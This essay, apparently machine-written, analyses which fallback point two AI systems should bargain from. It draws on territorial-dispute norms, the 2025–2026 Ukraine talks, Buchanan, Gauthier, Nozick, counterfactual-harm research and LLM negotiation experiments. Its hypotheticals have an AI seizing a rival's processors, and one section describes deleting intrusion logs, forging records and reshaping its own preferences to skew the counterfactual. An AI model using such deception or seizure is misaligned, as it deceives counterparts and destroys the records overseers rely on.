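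Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that neither the resources nor the ethnic ties of disputed areas can explain most escalations since 1945. They think the motive is more often to be seen seizing territory, and they trace many attempts to career incentives within armed forces. A rule that makes seized land worthless in later talks would do little to deter an officer who seizes it to gain a promotion.

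### The negotiations over Ukraine

All three rules appear in the talks between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine's internationally recognised borders are the ones it inherited from its time as a Soviet republic. Its 2022 peace plan called for Russia to withdraw fully to those borders, which would also reverse Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea. By late 2025, the line of contact had become the usual starting point for negotiations.

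In October 2025, US President Donald Trump called for the Russian and Ukrainian armies to stop where they were. On 21 October, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky and a group of European leaders backed him in a joint statement that described the current line of contact as the "starting point of negotiations". Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, objected that an immediate ceasefire would not address what Moscow calls the root causes of the war. Russia also wanted the part of Ukraine's eastern Donetsk region that its army had failed to capture.

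A 28-point American draft that became public in November 2025 would have frozen the front in the southern regions of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia but required Ukraine to withdraw from the part of Donetsk it still held. That area would have become a demilitarised zone that other countries recognised as Russian. The European counterproposal would have started talks on territory from the line of contact.

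Ukraine objected to the withdrawal on legal and military grounds. Its constitution doesn't allow the government to give up territory, and Zelensky argued that Russia would launch another attack from the area. Ukraine's strongest eastern defences are there, so handing it over would also weaken Ukraine in any later war. In Korea, by contrast, both armies had pulled back the same distance.

A year later, the dispute had changed little. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) describes the outline of a new American plan from October, which *The Economist* had reported, citing Ukrainian officials. The plan again included a demilitarised zone in the Donbas (Donetsk and neighbouring Luhansk). Ukraine would give up joining NATO in return for investment and membership of the European Union, and Russia would get some sanctions relief. Kyiv refused to surrender territory,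 and President Vladimir Putin insisted that the land had always been Russian.

Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026, their first direct talks in nine months. Zoria (2026) reported in *Day one in Abu Dhabi* that the Russian delegation came to discuss Europe's security order instead of a ceasefire and still demanded the rest of Donetsk. Lippold (2026) writes in *Peace Talks or a New Map of Europe?* that the only progress was on humanitarian matters such as prisoner exchanges and local truces. The Irish Times' *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington's negotiation tactics* (2026) reports that Washington then made a further request about Donetsk and Luhansk, which Zelensky said nobody had raised before.

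At the end of November, Zelensky repeated that Ukraine was ready to stop at the current line. *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* (Zoria, 2026) reports Zelensky's argument that Russia wants about 6,000 square kilometres more and would lose a million troops taking them, or roughly 170 for each square kilometre. Zelensky has reason to give a high figure, just as Putin has reason to suggest that the land will soon fall anyway. Ukraine is offering current holdings as the fallback, while Russia is asking for land it does not yet hold on the grounds that it can conquer it.

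Ukraine's ceasefire offer is narrower than *uti possidetis* was between European empires. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire* (2026) explains that the offer would halt the armies without recognising Russia's annexations. Russia would then have possession but not title, a distinction the Roman magistrate also made. It matters to countries outside the war too. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that more states may be tempted to try conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially if others recognise the transfer.

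In early December 2026 there was still no ceasefire. European, Ukrainian and American officials met on 4 December to agree a common position before further talks with Russia (Fenbert 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). A European framework for those talks has separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, guarantees for Ukraine and European security (Nowakowsky 2026, *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism*). A snapback clause normally restores sanctions if the sanctioned side breaks a deal, which would give the line some of the outside enforcement that Fortna found useful. Russia opposes another form of outside enforcement, a European force in Ukraine.

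### What carries over to other bargainers

A visible line, a date nobody can influence any more, and an outside enforcer would probably help A and B as much as they help states. The nearest equivalent of an old administrative border is a record of who controlled which processors before A and B had anything to dispute, made at that time. Like the French survey map, the record would be more convincing if it came from someone with no stake in the result.

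Land has some advantages over computing resources. Nobody can copy or hide a province, and an army usually needs weeks or months to take one, which gives the defender time to dig in and other countries time to react. A system that could seize a rival's processors within seconds could wait until just before the cut-off and still gain a lot. The norm against conquest, whatever its true strength, also developed among states that expected to deal with the same neighbours for generations. Two AI systems that meet only once, or that expect a successor to replace them within a year, would have less reason to care what others thought of a seizure.

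## The outcome had the agents never interacted

If A and B had never interacted, A would have had 40 units and B 30. With this outcome as the fallback, they divide the 100 units 55–45. A's seizure of 10 units doesn't affect the calculation, because A could not have taken anything from a system it had never met.

Counting holdings on the day before the seizure also gives 55–45, but only because nothing else has changed since. Suppose B had planned a data centre that would have brought it to 36 units by now, but spent the money on guarding against A instead. The earlier holdings are still 40 and 30, while the no-contact outcome is 40 and 36. Using the no-contact outcome makes the split 52–48, which gives B back half of the growth it lost. However, the 36 has to be estimated, because the data centre was never built.

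This fallback fits a common way of telling trade from extortion, which is to ask whether dealing with the other party leaves you better or worse off than if you had never met. An insurer covers a risk of fire that it didn't create, whereas a protection racket charges shops for protection from fires it would set itself.

With this fallback, B also gains nothing from being able to disable A's hardware, an ability that was worth 12.5 units to it when each side chose its fallback as a threat. The ability still matters if the talks fail. With a 60% chance of winning a war, B can expect 45 units from fighting, the same as its share of the 55–45 split. With a 65% chance, it could expect 50 and would have good reason to refuse 45.

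### Bargaining from the balance of predation

The economist James Buchanan thought bargaining had to start from what people could take and defend. In "Constitutional Contract", a chapter of his 1975 book *The Limits of Liberty*, two men who lived on separate islands end up on the same one. One puts in six units of effort to get ten units of bananas, and the other puts in five to get twelve. If each kept what he produced, either could gain by raiding the other's store. So both start raiding and guarding, until neither can do better by changing how much effort he spends on raiding and guarding.

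Buchanan calls this the natural equilibrium. He argues that the two men have no basis for a contract until they reach this equilibrium, because before then neither knows what he will have without one. In their first contract, they agree to disarm partially, which frees effort for growing food.

Buchanan wanted to explain how law and property could arise among unequal and self-interested people. He accepted that the weak might agree to work for the strong in return for slightly more than they could get in anarchy, a deal he described as a kind of slave contract. He also accepted that a strong raider may do better in the natural equilibrium than by living on his own produce, and would then reject a rule that everyone keeps what they produce.

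Suppose that raiding and guarding would leave A with 45 units and B with 15, and use up the other 10. A bargain that starts from there gives A 65 and B 35. A would refuse to go back to the 40 units it would have had without contact, since it has 45. But it would still prefer the 55 it gets from a bargain that starts from the no-contact outcome to no deal. The dispute is over whether A should hold out for 65.

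### Gauthier's proviso

In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) rejects both Buchanan's starting point and the game theorist John Harsanyi's, which is the outcome if both sides carry out their threats. Gauthier argues that the starting point must exclude whatever anyone gained by making someone else worse off. He calls this condition the proviso and takes it from Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that people who claim land must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

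Gauthier judges whether I have made you worse off by comparison with "the outcome that you would expect in my absence". In *Providing for Rights*, a critique of his argument, Hubin and Lambeth (1988) spell out the matching test, under which I gain if I do better than I would have in your absence. A's seizure violates the proviso because it leaves B with 20 units instead of 30 and A with 50 instead of 40.

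An action violates the proviso only if it meets both tests. Gauthier imagines people who fish along a river, one of whom dumps waste that kills fish downstream. The polluter is no better off than if nobody lived downstream, so the proviso allows the dumping. On this reading, the proviso would also allow A to ruin 10 of B's units as a by-product of its own work. A bargain would then start from 40 for A and 20 for B, and end at 60 and 40. The no-contact outcome is still 40 and 30, so it protects B better than Gauthier's rule does.

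### Why would a strong party accept it?

Gauthier's answer to Buchanan's strong raider, as Torek (1994) summarises it, is that complying with a bargain is rational only if the bargain's initial position is non-coercive. Gauthier expects cooperation on other terms to be unstable, and to depend on ideology, entrenched history or one side's better technology. If B settles for 35 because of earlier raids, it has good reason to cheat once the raids stop.

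How much that should worry A depends on how much of its payoff it would lose by enforcing the deal. If monitoring and punishing B would take more than 10 units, A is better off with 55 and a willing partner. If enforcement would take less, A should insist on 65. The loss could be close to zero if B can credibly commit to the deal when it signs. The abilities that would help AI systems reach agreements therefore weaken Gauthier's case for a fair starting point.

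B can also commit in advance to rejecting any deal based on raiding. A then has to choose between the 55 it would get from a fair deal and the 45 it would get from raiding. But A might already have committed to accepting no less than 65, in which case they reach no deal.

Gauthier's argument also applies only between parties that expect to gain from cooperating. A system that could take everything B has, and needs nothing more from B, would have no reason to accept the proviso. I think this is the hardest objection to answer, because B most needs protection from such a system.

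### What the proviso allows and forbids

Hubin and Lambeth object to the test itself. They imagine an area with two slave owners, one cruel and the other crueller. If the first didn't exist, the second would own all of the first one's slaves. By Gauthier's test, the first owner hasn't made the slaves worse off, though the proviso should rule out slavery. The same problem arises if a third system, C, would have taken 15 units from B had A not got there first. In A's absence B would have had 15, so A appears to have benefited B, and the split becomes 62.5–37.5.

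They also describe a doctor who puts people into a trance at night and uses their bodies for his own profit without their noticing. A could similarly run its own work on B's idle processors. If B lost nothing by this, it would be owed no payment when judged against the no-contact outcome. Gauthier could reply that the victims would prefer not to be used, and so are worse off. But then what counts as harm depends on what people happen to want, and anyone with unusual preferences could restrict what others do.

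In other cases the proviso forbids too much. A bounty hunter who earns a fee by returning a fugitive to the person he injured leaves the fugitive worse off than if he had never met the hunter, yet few people would object. Punishment can violate the proviso in the same way.

The no-contact outcome has a related weakness, because it contains no penalty. If A's seizure is proven, A only goes back to where it would have been. With a one-in-five chance that nobody can prove the seizure, taking 10 units raises A's share by 2 on average, so theft is worthwhile whenever it uses up less than 2 units.

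### Threats, offers and the normal course of events

Robert Nozick needed a baseline for a narrower purpose, distinguishing threats from offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion points out that "your money or your life" is robbery when a mugger proposes it, but could be a life-saving offer from a drug company. In a 1969 essay, Nozick classed a proposal as a threat if it would leave its recipient worse off than the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and as an offer if it would not.

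Nozick's best-known hard case is a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does what he asks. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two comparisons disagree, Nozick uses the baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

If A took a unit from B every month and then proposed to stop for a fee, a fallback predicted from A's past behaviour would make the proposal count as an offer rather than a threat. The no-contact outcome is a better fallback here, because A can't change it by repeating its raids.

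The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the usual course of events is an unstable standard. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, gives his example of a merchant who raises prices. Customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", in which the merchant is absent. The customers would then have no goods to buy, so even the higher price is an offer.

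David Zimmerman, another philosopher, would remove less of the history. He imagines a destitute person on an island who is offered work for a pittance. If the employer has been preventing people from building boats, Zimmerman compares the wage with what the worker could have had without that interference, and calls the offer coercive. For A and B, this approach would remove the seizure but keep any useful contact. B might then keep the benefit of techniques it had learned from A, which the no-contact outcome would take away.

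### Armstrong's tree and Christiano's alternative

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong drew extortion as a short tree of choices. The extorter can do nothing, which leads to the default outcome, or make a threat. The target then surrenders or resists. If it resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or backs down.

A threat alone isn't extortion, since anyone who negotiates a price is implicitly threatening to walk away. Armstrong also requires that carrying out the threat would leave the target worse off than at the default, and that the extorter made the threat only to force a surrender.

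Armstrong's conditions for extortion don't include fairness. After A's seizure, B might threaten to disable A's hardware unless A returned the 10 units. The attack would cut A from 50 units to 20, which is below its no-contact outcome of 40. So B's threat counts as extortion, even though returning the units would leave each side with what it would have had if they had never met.

Armstrong's main point is that people who disagree about whether something is extortion usually disagree about the default. If a photographer sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them, it looks like blackmail. If they had wandered into the background of another shot, he could say that he was charging for the trouble of suppressing it. The case is less clear if he works in a park because such couples meet there, or if he has no such plan but only photographers who work in such places earn enough to stay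 in business. Armstrong thinks settling on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust to a default once they know it.

*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, an earlier online discussion, asks why the default should have any special status, given that it didn't happen. Without a default, though, everyone who could have blown up your car but didn't would seem to have given you a gift.

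Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested replacing the default with what the other side would have done if it had thought that trade or extortion was impossible. The idea comes from the observation that an agent is better off if others know that it will respond to offers of trade but not to threats.

Christiano's test works well for B's threat to disable A's hardware, because it removes harm done for leverage. B would lose 5 units by attacking, so it would never attack if it thought A couldn't be made to give anything up. But the test doesn't remove harm done for direct gain. A took its 10 units because it wanted them, and would have taken them even if it had thought no deal with B was possible. Christiano's counterfactual is therefore today's 50 and 20, not the no-contact outcome of 40 and 30.

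The two tests can also differ when one side would have been generous. One participant in the blackmail discussion imagines a passer-by who demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child from a pond. If the passer-by would have saved the child for free had payment seemed impossible, the demand is extortion by Christiano's test. Compared with no contact, the demand is a trade, because the child would have drowned if the passer-by had never been there.

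*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on preventing threats, suggests judging a practice as a whole instead of each single case. A law that punishes bystanders for failing to help is technically extortion if they would otherwise have walked past. But most people are better off in a world with such a law, which may be why they accept it. This approach could help designers choose a rule for many systems, but A and B would still need two numbers.

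### Computing a history that never happened

To find the no-contact outcome, A and B need a causal model, which is a set of equations for how the relevant variables depend on one another. They would remove their effects on each other, run the model forward to the present, and see what each agent holds. They can check parts of the model against real data, such as how fast B's data centres usually grow, but they can't check the result because they only observe the history in which they met.

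Researchers who study harm have the same difficulty. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) discusses the popular definition that a treatment harms a patient if the patient would have done better without it. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. A randomised trial doesn't solve this, because it shows how each group fared but not which treated patients would have done better untreated.

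They illustrate the problem with made-up trials of tuberculosis treatments. The outcomes are scored from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

Strong antibiotics leave between a half and two thirds of patients better off than no treatment. The exact share depends on whether the patients the drug cures are the ones who would have died untreated, which the trial can't show. Weak antibiotics leave between a half and two thirds of patients better off than strong ones, yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. A doctor who tried to harm as few patients as possible could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to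 weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing averages, which a trial can measure and which never produce such a circle. Similarly, if many pairs of similar AI systems existed and some had never interacted, A and B could use the average holdings of the isolated ones as the fallback. But that average might be badly wrong for B in particular. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that an action that is better on average may leave many individuals worse off.

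Other researchers estimate a range instead of an exact value. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) shows that observational data can put limits on average harm under certain assumptions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses only an AI system's outward behaviour to derive limits on how much harm the system believes its decisions cause. A range may be good enough for bargaining, since an error in the fallback estimate changes each agent's share by only half as much. If A and B agree that B would have had between 26 and 34 units, B's share must be between 43 and 47.

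### Supplying the default from outside

Even with a causal model, someone has to choose what to compare the outcome with. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm relative to a default level of well-being. An event harms someone if the outcome falls below that default and the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where the default is to get one, but not in a country where waiters don't expect tips. They give no general method for choosing the default and, like Armstrong, think that many disagreements about harm are really disagreements about the default.

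Their definition does handle the crueller slave owner. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so a simple comparison implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him and remove the heart attack. Batman then lives, so the heart attack harmed him. If A and B hold fixed the fact that C took nothing, B would have had 30 units without A, and the split returns to 55–45.

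The method requires a detailed model of who did what and when. Deciding whether harm occurred is also intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice because most models will be small, but a model of two AI systems' whole histories might be large.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what an agent did with a default action rather than with a default level of well-being. The no-contact outcome is closer to their approach, with staying away as the default action. They object that Beckers and colleagues' definition counts as harmful some actions that intuitively are not. Beckers and colleagues object in turn that if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, an obvious choice, a doctor who follows them could never harm a patient, even one who has a terrible allergic reaction.

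### Doing nothing and never existing

Earlier work on the side effects of AI systems shows how much depends on the exact meaning of "absence". Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to train simple agents to do a task without disrupting their surroundings. Their agents lose points according to how far the world has moved from a baseline, for which they compared three candidates:

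- The starting state is how things were when the agent began. In a toy sushi restaurant, this leads the agent to take a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it.
- The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then puts it back, because without the agent the vase would have broken.
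- The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in its latest step. It avoids both problems, as long as the penalty includes delayed effects.

The starting-state baseline resembles holdings at a past date, and the inaction baseline resembles the no-contact outcome. The stepwise inaction baseline is better suited to training than to bargaining, because it would penalise the seizure only when A took the units. After that, the baseline would include the stolen units, as current holdings do.

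*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing isn't always safe, and that undoing an earlier effect is sometimes desirable. A returning the 10 units would be an example of the second. Doing nothing can be unsafe when two systems already depend on each other. Suppose A runs the cooling in B's data centres. If A did nothing from today, B's chips would overheat, whereas if A had never existed, B would have bought its cooling elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues used an agent that takes no action as the baseline, but they mention that in 2017 Armstrong and Levinstein used an AI that nobody ever turns on.

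The table keeps A's fallback at 40 and changes only what B would have had without A.

| What A's absence means | B's fallback | Split |
|---|---|---|
| B carries on alone | 30 | 55–45 |
| B buys its cooling elsewhere from the start | 28 | 56–44 |
| C takes 15 units from B | 15 | 62.5–37.5 |
| A stops running B's cooling today | 5 | 67.5–32.5 |
| B never exists, because A created it | 0 | 70–30 |

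The last row is the most troubling because if A trained B, almost anything that A leaves B with counts as a gain. Hubin and Lambeth raise the same problem about parents, who would have to treat their children very badly before the children were worse off than if their parents had never existed. It isn't even clear that B's payoff without A should be zero, since a system that never existed has no payoff. Imagining that A was only briefly absent avoids these problems, but then the loser of any fair competition would have been better off without the winner.

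Two systems can also affect each other without meeting. If both buy chips from the same manufacturer, each raises the price for the other, just as Buchanan's two men have less to live on when they share an island. Removing such effects may not change the split much, because both fallbacks can rise by similar amounts. For example, if A would have had 44 units and B 33 without these effects, the split is 55.5–44.5.

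Shared training data is harder to remove. If B learned partly from text that A wrote, a world without A contains a different B, with different abilities and perhaps different goals. The model then has to predict what this different B would have achieved, and it is doubtful that the different B's holdings are relevant to what the actual B should get.

### Manipulating the counterfactual

Because nobody can observe the no-contact outcome, each side can try to change what the other believes about it.

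One method is to make contact early and claim credit later. Suppose A sends B unrequested technical advice while B has only 15 units, and B then grows to 30. A can argue that its advice caused half of the growth, so B would have had only 22.5 units on its own. If B can't disprove this, its share falls from 45 to 41.25. A system that foresees this tactic might refuse useful help from strangers, or accept it only with a signed statement that the help creates no debt.

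A side can also destroy or forge records. A might delete the logs that show when it first entered B's network and present the 10 units as its own growth. It could also take the units before the official first contact, so that it already held them when the imagined history begins. Records kept by a neutral party would help against both. Forecasts that each side deposits before it learns of the other would be better evidence of where it was heading, though a system that expected to negotiate someday would have reason to make its forecasts optimistic.

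An agent can also defeat Christiano's test by changing its own preferences, which Demski saw as a way to exploit equilibrium fallbacks. A participant in the blackmail discussion noticed that if an agent has made itself sadistic, its offer not to hurt B looks like a trade. B could argue that the agent became sadistic only because it expected others to give in, but B would have to prove this about the agent's past reasoning. Changing preferences doesn't help when the fallback is the no-contact outcome, because an agent that had never met B could not have hurt B.

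## A default set by the designers

The no-contact outcome depends on a history that nobody can observe. A default that the designers set in advance avoids this problem, because A and B can look it up instead of estimating it. Contract law has similar defaults, which fill gaps in contracts. Stone argues in *Democratic Defaults* that these rules should help the parties talk, and should apply if those talks fail.

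The simplest default gives neither side anything. When both fallbacks are 0, the surplus is the full 100 units, and A and B split it 50–50 whatever they held before. The table compares this with four other kinds of default, using made-up payoffs where the rule doesn't specify them.

| What happens if talks fail | Fallback for A and B | Surplus | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side gets anything | 0, 0 | 100 | 50–50 |
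| Each gets a fixed half of the 70 units they hold | 35, 35 | 30 | 50–50 |
| A coin toss decides who controls the pooled resources | 50, 50 on average | 0 | 50–50 |
| An arbitrator awards 60 and 40, and charges each side 5 | 55, 35 | 10 | 60–40 |
| The developers take over and settle on 55–45, after a delay that uses up 10 units on each side | 45, 35 | 20 | 55–45 |

The first three defaults lead to the same split, but a breakdown wastes 100 units under the first, 30 under the second and none under the third. If A and B don't mind risk, the coin toss gives them no reason to negotiate. The arbitrator could be a program, such as the war simulator described earlier. Handing the decision back to people mostly moves the problem to the developers, who then need a fallback of their own.

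### What makes a designed default work

A designed default should not depend on what the agents do during the talks. Suppose an arbitrator always awards the midpoint between the two sides' last positions. If A asks for 70 and B offers 40, A gets 55. If A lowers its demand to 60, it gets 50. Every unit A concedes reduces its award by half a unit, so A has a reason to concede nothing.

Someone also has to enforce the default. Under the 0 and 0 rule, an enforcer would have to take 50 units from A and 20 from B if the talks failed. Both agents and both developers would then rather reopen the talks than lose everything. If the enforcer would let them, the real fallback is another round of talks, and the agents will bargain with that in mind. The enforcer therefore needs control of the resources beforehand, perhaps by holding the access keys to the processors, and must have no power to reopen the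 talks. A milder default is more credible because fewer people would want to waive it.

The agents must also be unable to do better by fighting. Suppose A had a 20% chance of winning a war over 100 units, and each side would lose 15 units by fighting. A could expect 5 units from the war, and B could expect 65. B would reject a 50–50 split, even if the protocol prescribed it, unless something prevented B from fighting.

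Enforcers don't need to be certain of stopping an attack. If a stopped attack left B with nothing, B would accept 50 as long as the enforcers had more than a 23% chance of success. If designers can't provide even that level of enforcement, they could give B a better default. Fallbacks of 0 for A and 32 for B lead to a split of 34 for A and 66 for B, just enough to keep B from fighting. But a default that follows the balance of power also rewards whoever builds weapons.

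### Agents that toss a coin

Computer scientists were working on defaults for artificial negotiators long before language models. In the 1990s, Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* presented rules for agents whose makers have different goals. Many of its examples involve blocks on a table. In one, an agent wants the white block on top of the black one and the other agent wants the reverse, so no arrangement satisfies both. If they don't agree, the blocks stay where they are and both agents fail.

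Zlotkin and Rosenschein let the agents toss a coin instead. The winner goes on to achieve its goal, and the agents negotiate over how to weight the coin. Suppose success is worth g₁ to the first agent and g₂ to the second, after subtracting the work involved. If the first agent wins with probability p, the product of their gains is

p × g₁ × (1 − p) × g₂.

This is largest when p is one half, whatever g₁ and g₂ are. An agent that cares ten times as much as its opponent still gets an even chance. With side payments, the agent that cares more could achieve its goal and compensate the other, but these agents have no money.

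The coin toss fails if the blocks already stand the way one agent wants them, because that agent will let the talks collapse. If the default is to leave things as they are, whoever likes the present situation has a complete veto.

Agents that want incompatible things may still have some work in common. In another example, both agents want to swap two blocks in one stack, but they disagree about where a third block should go. Achieving everything alone would cost an agent 10 units of work, and success is worth 12. If they toss a coin at once, each can expect a gain of 1. If they first do the swap together, at a cost of 2 each, and then toss a coin over the third block, each can expect 3. (Zlotkin and Rosenschein print 4, but that leaves out the work the loser has already done.)

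Agents can also prefer a gamble to an agreement that achieves both their goals. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a larger puzzle in which achieving both goals would take each agent an average of 24 units of work. Each goal is worth 26, so each agent would gain 2. The agents could instead do only the shared part, which takes 4 units each, and toss a coin to decide whose goal to complete. The winner does 10 more units of work and gains 12 overall, while the loser loses 4. Each agent's expected gain is 4, so both prefer the gamble, even though one of them is certain to fail.

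Even when every agent knows the default, an agent can misstate how bad that default would be for it. Suppose a joint plan has an easy role that takes 2 units of work and a hard role that takes 6. Success is worth 3 units of work to one agent and 6 to the other. The Nash solution gives the first agent the easy role seven times out of eight, so it does 2.5 units of work on average and the other does 5.5. Because the agent that cares more about success does more than twice as much work, both agents have a reason to pretend they care less.

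### How bad should failure be?

A harsh default makes almost any agreement attractive, but it wastes more when talks fail. Each failure wastes 100 units if the fallbacks are 0 and 0, compared with 30 if they are 40 and 30. The harsher default therefore wastes less on average only if it cuts the failure rate by more than 70%.

Harsh defaults also favour whichever side loses less from them. Suppose failed talks shut down both systems for a month, reducing A's fallback from 40 units to 10 and B's from 30 to 20. The split between A and B would move from 55–45 to 45–55. The arithmetic is the same as when B threatened A's hardware, but here the threat comes from the designers instead of B.

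If the default is mild, the parties may have nothing to negotiate. Some researchers found this when they built a tool for dividing a charitable budget between moral outlooks. At first, an outlook that reached no agreement got its own slice of the budget to spend as it wished. Most outlooks already had a cause that suited them very well, so every outlook preferred its own slice to any compromise. When the researchers changed the default to a neutral zero, compromises appeared, but many outlooks would still have preferred their own slice. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, starts from a rule similar to the tool's first default, under which each moral theory gets resources in proportion to how likely a person thinks it is to be true.

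One of them illustrated the effect of the default with two outlooks, concern for suffering everywhere and concern only for what happens nearby.

| | Value to the first outlook | Value to the second outlook | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X, compared with the present course | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Option Y, compared with the present course | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Option X, compared with the worst possible outcome | 10,002 | 12 | about 120,000 |
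| Option Y, compared with the worst possible outcome | 10,004 | 8 | about 80,000 |

The Nash solution is Y in the first comparison and X in the second. The first outlook rates the worst outcome so far below both X and Y that the 2 units between them hardly affect the product. The second outlook rates the worst outcome only a little below them, so its preference determines the result.

### When no fallback exists to be discovered

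Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the Nash solution to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory bargains with a weight equal to the person's confidence in it. Because theories don't really negotiate, there is no fact about what they would do if they disagreed, and the fallback is purely a design choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three kinds:

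- Each theory gets the worst payoff that any available option would give it. No single option has to be the worst for every theory, so this fallback may be an outcome that could never happen.
- The person picks one theory at random, weighted by confidence, and does what it recommends.
- The person does something fixed from outside, such as nothing at all.

The first kind depends on which options are on the list. In one of their examples, a grant-maker is undecided between a theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

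| Application | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the grant-maker has equal confidence in both theories. Without the rat experiments, the worst payoffs are 10 and 0, and the disease project has the largest product of gains (5 × 9 = 45). Adding the rat experiments changes the worst payoffs to −50 and 0, and the cash transfers then win, with 60 × 10 = 600 against 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease project. An application that would not be funded under either theory has changed the decision, and the new choice is worse under the theory that rates the rat experiments at −50.

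Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore see a reason to ignore any option that is worse than another for at least one theory and better for none. An AI system that could add options to the list before talks began could exploit a rule that took such options into account.

A bad enough fallback can outweigh a large difference in confidence. Suppose the person has 99% confidence in one theory and 1% in another, and the two disagree over a single choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula can settle the choice entirely in favor of the 1% theory. This happens if failing to agree is no worse than losing the choice by that theory's standards, but is so much worse by the other theory's standards that the difference is more than 99 times what the choice is worth.

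A protocol that applied its default to each dispute separately could prevent trades that benefit both sides. In another example, two theories disagree about two issues, and each cares much more about a different one. If the person settles the issues separately, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss on each, which gives each theory 0 on average. If the person settles them together, each theory wins the issue it cares about more and gets 9 out of a possible 10.

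*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concludes in its 2019 version that bargaining is worse than maximising expected moral value, but the published version (2024) leaves the question open.

### Language models with an imposed fallback

Agents may fail to agree even when the default is simple, known and impossible to manipulate. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, two copies of a small language model, Gemma3-12B, bargained over road space. One represented all the self-driving vehicles on a road and the other the human-driven ones. They had up to five rounds to reach a deal. In each round, both claimed a share of the road, and they had a deal if their claims added up to no more than 100%. If they never reached one, the simulation divided the road in proportion to the amount of each kind of traffic, regardless of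 what the agents had claimed.

Every extra round reduced the value of the outcome by a tenth, so the default gave each side only 66% of what the same share would have been worth in the first round. The agents knew all this and had no way to fight.

The experiment covered 45 mixtures of traffic, four combinations of aggressive and fair-minded agents, and versions with and without background knowledge about traffic. Three runs of each setup produced 1,080 negotiations, of which 69.4% ended in agreement. The agents' instructions made a very large difference.

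| Instructions | Agreement with traffic knowledge | Agreement without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.9% | 29.6% |
| Only the human drivers' agent fair-minded | 54.8% | 70.4% |
| Both fair-minded | 99.3% | 100% |

When the two kinds of traffic were equally dense, the default was an even split, yet agreement was also less common (57.5%) than when the densities differed (about 70%).

In one negotiation between aggressive agents, the default would give the self-driving vehicles 78% of the road and the human-driven ones 22% if the two sides failed to agree. Over the five rounds, the self-driving side lowered its claim from 85% to 65% and the human-driven side raised its claim from 30% to 50%, so their claims added up to 115% every time. The human-driven side moved second and could have accepted the remaining 35% in the last round. It claimed 50% instead, and received 22% under the default.

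That agent's private notes are mostly about showing resolve rather than what it would get if the talks failed. However, it was instructed to bargain aggressively, and Gemma3-12B is far weaker than today's best models. Every run also used the same default rule, so the experiment can't show whether a harsher or milder one would have produced more agreements.

### Does arbitration discourage concessions?

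People have long used designed defaults in pay disputes, where a stalled negotiation often goes to an arbitrator. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any settlement. Critics argue that this discourages both sides from making concessions, because arbitrators tend to split the difference.

Final-offer arbitration, which is used for baseball salaries, is meant to fix this. Each side submits an offer, and the arbitrator must pick one of the two. Suppose the arbitrator thinks A should get 55. If A asks for 70 and B offers 45, A gets 45 because B's offer is closer to 55. If A had asked for 64, its offer would have been closer and it would have got 64.

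Laboratory experiments support the worry about chilling, but their results differ on how to prevent it. In *The impact of compulsory arbitration on bargaining behavior*, about 10% of negotiations ended in dispute when a dispute left both sides with nothing, and a third did under conventional arbitration. Final-offer arbitration raised the dispute rate only slightly, and 80% of the results were equal splits, compared with fewer than half when there was no arbitrator.

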